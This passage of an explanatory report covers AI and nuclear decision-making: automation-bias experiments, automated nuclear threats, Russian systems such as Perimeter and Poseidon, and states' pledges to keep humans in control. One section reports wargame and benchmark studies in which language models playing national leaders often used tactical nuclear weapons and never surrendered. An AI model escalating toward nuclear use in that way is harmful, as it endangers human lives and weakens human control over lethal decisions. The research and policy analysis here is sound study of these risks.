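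A much larger experiment found that trust depends on what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, chosen at random. The recommendation could be wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

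People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. People switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

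These results give some support to training officers in the limits of AI, but the differences are modest. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people's knowledge at random, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain their caution. Their main measure counts switches after both good and bad advice, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. The public may be a fair substitute for junior personnel who identify aircraft, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, but not for a president deciding whether to retaliate.

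*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment with military personnel published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real AI system for choosing conventional targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli participants showed strong algorithm aversion (a reluctance to accept a machine's advice), which is the opposite of automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced it.

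If this also applies to nuclear weapons, the enormous stakes might make officers more sceptical of a machine. But people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's blog made this point by quoting the paper's account of reports from Gaza, where many operators allegedly approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

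Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep control, but he and Joshua Schwartz tested an important exception. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader could make the threat more believable by letting a computer carry it out, as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version he keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

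In the first study, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely and an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second study, of about 1,060 people, used softer wording. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

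In the third study, 117 members of the British Parliament each read both versions in random order. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. They still put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and they did not think the automated system was significantly more prone to accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or expected backing down to be easier to justify.

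*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the research as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Among the politicians, only the effect on backing down appeared. The experiment's scenario also included confirmation from British and American intelligence that the automated system was on. A real leader would have to convince a rival of this, which is a major obstacle because the rival might not believe it. Members of Parliament answering a survey do not face the consequences of their choices, so their answers are weak evidence of what a prime minister would do.

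### Language models as leaders

Other researchers have tested the AI models instead of their users. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

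| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

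GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, the result suggests that time pressure could affect an AI adviser as well as the leader it advises, and that tests without a deadline could make a model look safer than it is.

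The high rates of nuclear use may partly reflect the game's rules. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Winning by escalating under these rules does not show that a player would ignore the threat of retaliation in a real crisis.

Models recommended nuclear use much less often when tested with a different method. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of several options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, collecting 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Recommendations to either threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE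 to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The two sets of results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, it would use them in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is far below the 64 per cent he found for GPT-5.2, which both studies tested. The rules and the growing pressure of a long crisis could explain the rest of the difference.

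Jensen and colleagues also tested framing. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. The choice of country mattered more, with an average rate of nuclear recommendations of 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias.

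The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who consulted such a system once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency would not make the advice safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

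OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of models than the three Payne tested and the Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 that Jensen and colleagues tested. The newer models could be more or less cautious. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear from their figures whether the models were more willing to threaten nuclear war than experts would have been.

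A model that plays a leader or answers a multiple-choice question is also different from an AI adviser inside a real command system. The adviser would have classified data, instructions from its operators and officers who could question it. Its influence would depend on whether those officers accepted its advice, and neither study included people who could accept or reject it.

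## What nuclear-armed states have built and promised

Governments keep most details of their nuclear command systems secret, so the public knows more about their promises than about what they have built. Discussion of nuclear automation focuses mostly on two Russian systems, one dating from the 1980s and one that may not yet be in service.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, into service in 1985 because it feared that an American strike could kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. Much of the usual account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system. In a crisis, the high command switches Perimeter on, and its sensors monitor the country for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detect an attack and the links to the General Staff have failed, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The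 officers can then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Yarynich says the officers make the final decision and that the Soviet Union considered but rejected a fully automatic system, but others have described a machine that could launch the missiles without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders know little about how Russia has changed it.

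Even in Yarynich's version, the human safeguard is weak, because the officers would have lost contact with everyone who might know more. But a leader who trusts Perimeter has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he waited and died. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discussed why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. One likely reason is that American submarines at sea are harder to destroy.

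### Poseidon

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, along with other weapons meant to get past American missile defences. A submarine would release Poseidon, which would then cross an ocean to attack a coastal city or naval base. It would have to steer itself for most of the journey, out of radio contact.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report from October, that probably no autonomous nuclear weapon was yet in operation. At the end of that month, Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon drone and that the drone's reactor had run. A successful test would not mean that Poseidon had been deployed, and the announcement left open whether anyone could recall the drone.

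A person would presumably decide to launch Poseidon, as with a ballistic missile, and nobody could recall either weapon after launch. But a missile from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, whereas a drone travelling at 100 km an hour would take 50 hours to cover 5,000 km. In those two days the governments could agree a ceasefire, or discover that the war had begun with a false alarm, while the weapon was still on its way. Poseidon is also too slow to be good at destroying missiles before they launch. It is better suited to retaliation, so it is more a sign that Russia worries about its own second-strike capability than a reason for other states to worry about theirs.

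### AI in command systems today

American commanders have been fairly open about using AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes two heads of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. In October 2024, one credited advanced AI with providing "decision advantage". In March 2026, the next commander called AI and machine learning, which help interpret large streams of data, "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

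These statements confirm that Strategic Command uses AI, but not for which tasks. The command helps to choose and vet targets, and it also prepares to carry out launch orders. The commander's description could fit a program that sorts intelligence reports or one that identifies missile launches, and these carry very different risks.

Su and colleagues collected what other governments have disclosed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that his service was introducing AI to automate some routine operations. He called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" because the technology had not yet been fully studied. When asked about nuclear command in 2025, Britain's defence ministry said that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. China is building a network of early-warning radars and satellites,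 but Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and that effort.

Claims beyond this are mostly inference. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, describes three powers integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are spending billions on AI but not on putting it into nuclear decisions. It adds that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share such power, and that in China only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. The two accounts could both be right if "nuclear infrastructure" includes maintenance and intelligence. But even if only Xi can give the order, software may already have filtered or summarised the information he bases it on.

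There is better evidence that fear of AI has influenced arguments for new weapons. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, that argued for road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. They also report that Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. The United States and Pakistan also had other reasons to want more capable missiles, so it is hard to judge how much AI contributed.

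### The promises up to Lima

In January 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements that followed.

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France became the first nuclear-armed states to promise human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did so in a joint working paper submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration repeated most of this language in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, and promised to keep a human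 in the loop for decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

"Informing" is the most demanding word in these texts because it could cover warning and intelligence as well as the order itself. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions those are.

Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons worried that the principle would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate, and the United States left it out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it sought wide support. Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control* that a State Department official urged China and Russia in 2024 to match the American pledge. That September, China declined to endorse a Seoul summit blueprint that contained the three allies' wording.

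Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they did not sign a treaty. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published an account, and Su and colleagues cite both for the commitment. The White House added that the two leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully.

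Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he wanted a basic principle the two governments could build on. He said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep to it.

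### Since Lima

The Trump administration renewed the American pledge in its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, promising to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

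Congress has written a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions, but it does not mention informing those decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon.

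Other nuclear powers have moved closer to the principle. When Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia and India have since stated one.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
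| Britain and France | Joint working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| China | Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to NPT conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul blueprint, 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
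| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position as of October 2025 | – |

The United States and China also resumed talks on AI. In September 2026, two Democrats in Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

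Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be much broader than the Lima statement because it would also cover conventional war. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and being "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of them.

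New START has expired, and Perry World House notes that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without agreement on a final document. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

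### What the Lima wording allows

The two Russian systems show how little the Lima wording would forbid. Perimeter keeps humans in control if officers in the bunker make the final decision, even though they know very little and the head of state is not among them. Poseidon also complies if a person orders its launch, however long the drone then travels alone. Only the fully automatic version of Perimeter, whose existence is in dispute, would clearly break the rule.

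The statement also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. Software could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and draft response options, and a president could choose one with three minutes left. The president would still make the decision, but automation bias could reduce it to a formality. The American, British and French wording covers more, though none of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical.

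The pledges also do not cover conventional weapons that use AI. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues report that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a Pakistani think tank. The danger came mainly from the target and the flight time, which would have been the same with older guidance.

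In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions don't apply to Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and don't protect the radars Russia uses to detect an attack. Yet in its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, Russia claims a right to respond with nuclear weapons to aggression by a non-nuclear state that has the support of a nuclear-armed one.

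### Whether a vague pledge helps

The best argument for the pledge is that China accepted it while refusing to discuss limits on its arsenal. The pledge has also survived a change of US president, and lawmakers can cite it, as Lieu and Markey did. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, called the Lima statement "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. A precise text might have taken years to negotiate, and China might have refused it.

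But the pledge was easy to accept because it ruled out something leaders did not want to do anyway. Saltini and Pan write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that, without benchmarks, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly identifies autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as new routes to escalation that existing initiatives do not adequately address.

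Statements of principle also have a discouraging record. In January 2022, the leaders of five nuclear powers reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

The critics are right about the size of the gap, but they do not show that the pledge has made anyone less careful. The pledge reduces a small risk with almost no downside. Its larger value depends on whether governments build on it. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

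### Making human control specific

The usual terms for human control come from conventional weapons. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. These terms suit a drone better than a nuclear decision, in which hundreds of people may handle the information before a leader sees it.

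Su and colleagues therefore suggest examining each function of the command system separately, including warning, targeting and decision support. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons offers some criteria: operators should understand what a system can do, have room for judgement and be able to interrupt it or switch it off. For early warning, a government could apply these by requiring an officer to confirm any alarm with data the same software has not processed. For advice to leaders, it could require staff to prepare at least one option without the software.

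Such rules are specific enough for a government to test its own staff against them, but agreeing on them internationally would be harder. In December 2024 Russia objected to using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The terms are vague, but a state that wants to avoid committing itself could use the same objection to block any definition.

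Verification is a bigger obstacle, because inspectors cannot see whether an officer weighed a warning or simply approved it. No government is likely to let a rival examine its command software, since the inspection could reveal weaknesses the rival could attack. The next software update could also make any findings obsolete. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that international limits on AI would be difficult to verify and recommends that states set their own limits.

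A fail-safe review is one way to do so. The United States conducted one in 2022 to look for ways its nuclear systems could fail or be misused, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has urged other nuclear powers to follow. Su and colleagues want such reviews to include failures of AI models. A country would benefit from finding a flaw in its own warning system even if its rivals conducted no reviews. However, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, which limits what a review can find.

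Other proposals need cooperation. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls for a formal, preferably binding commitment by the major nuclear powers and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. But a firebreak would be software, and an enemy might try to trigger it to prevent retaliation.

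Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they present as an achievable early goal. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because states could otherwise evade it by labeling their nuclear weapons as conventional. It would also be harder to achieve than they suggest, because Russia would have to give up its Poseidon torpedo, which it has already tested.

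Rules for behaviour may be easier, since states can observe whether others follow them. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A modern version could govern how uncrewed submarines behave near crewed ones. They also suggest hotlines for incidents involving military AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. A state could use a hotline to give notice of a test, or to explain an accident before the other side retaliated, though a call could not establish within 45 seconds what an incoming missile was carrying.
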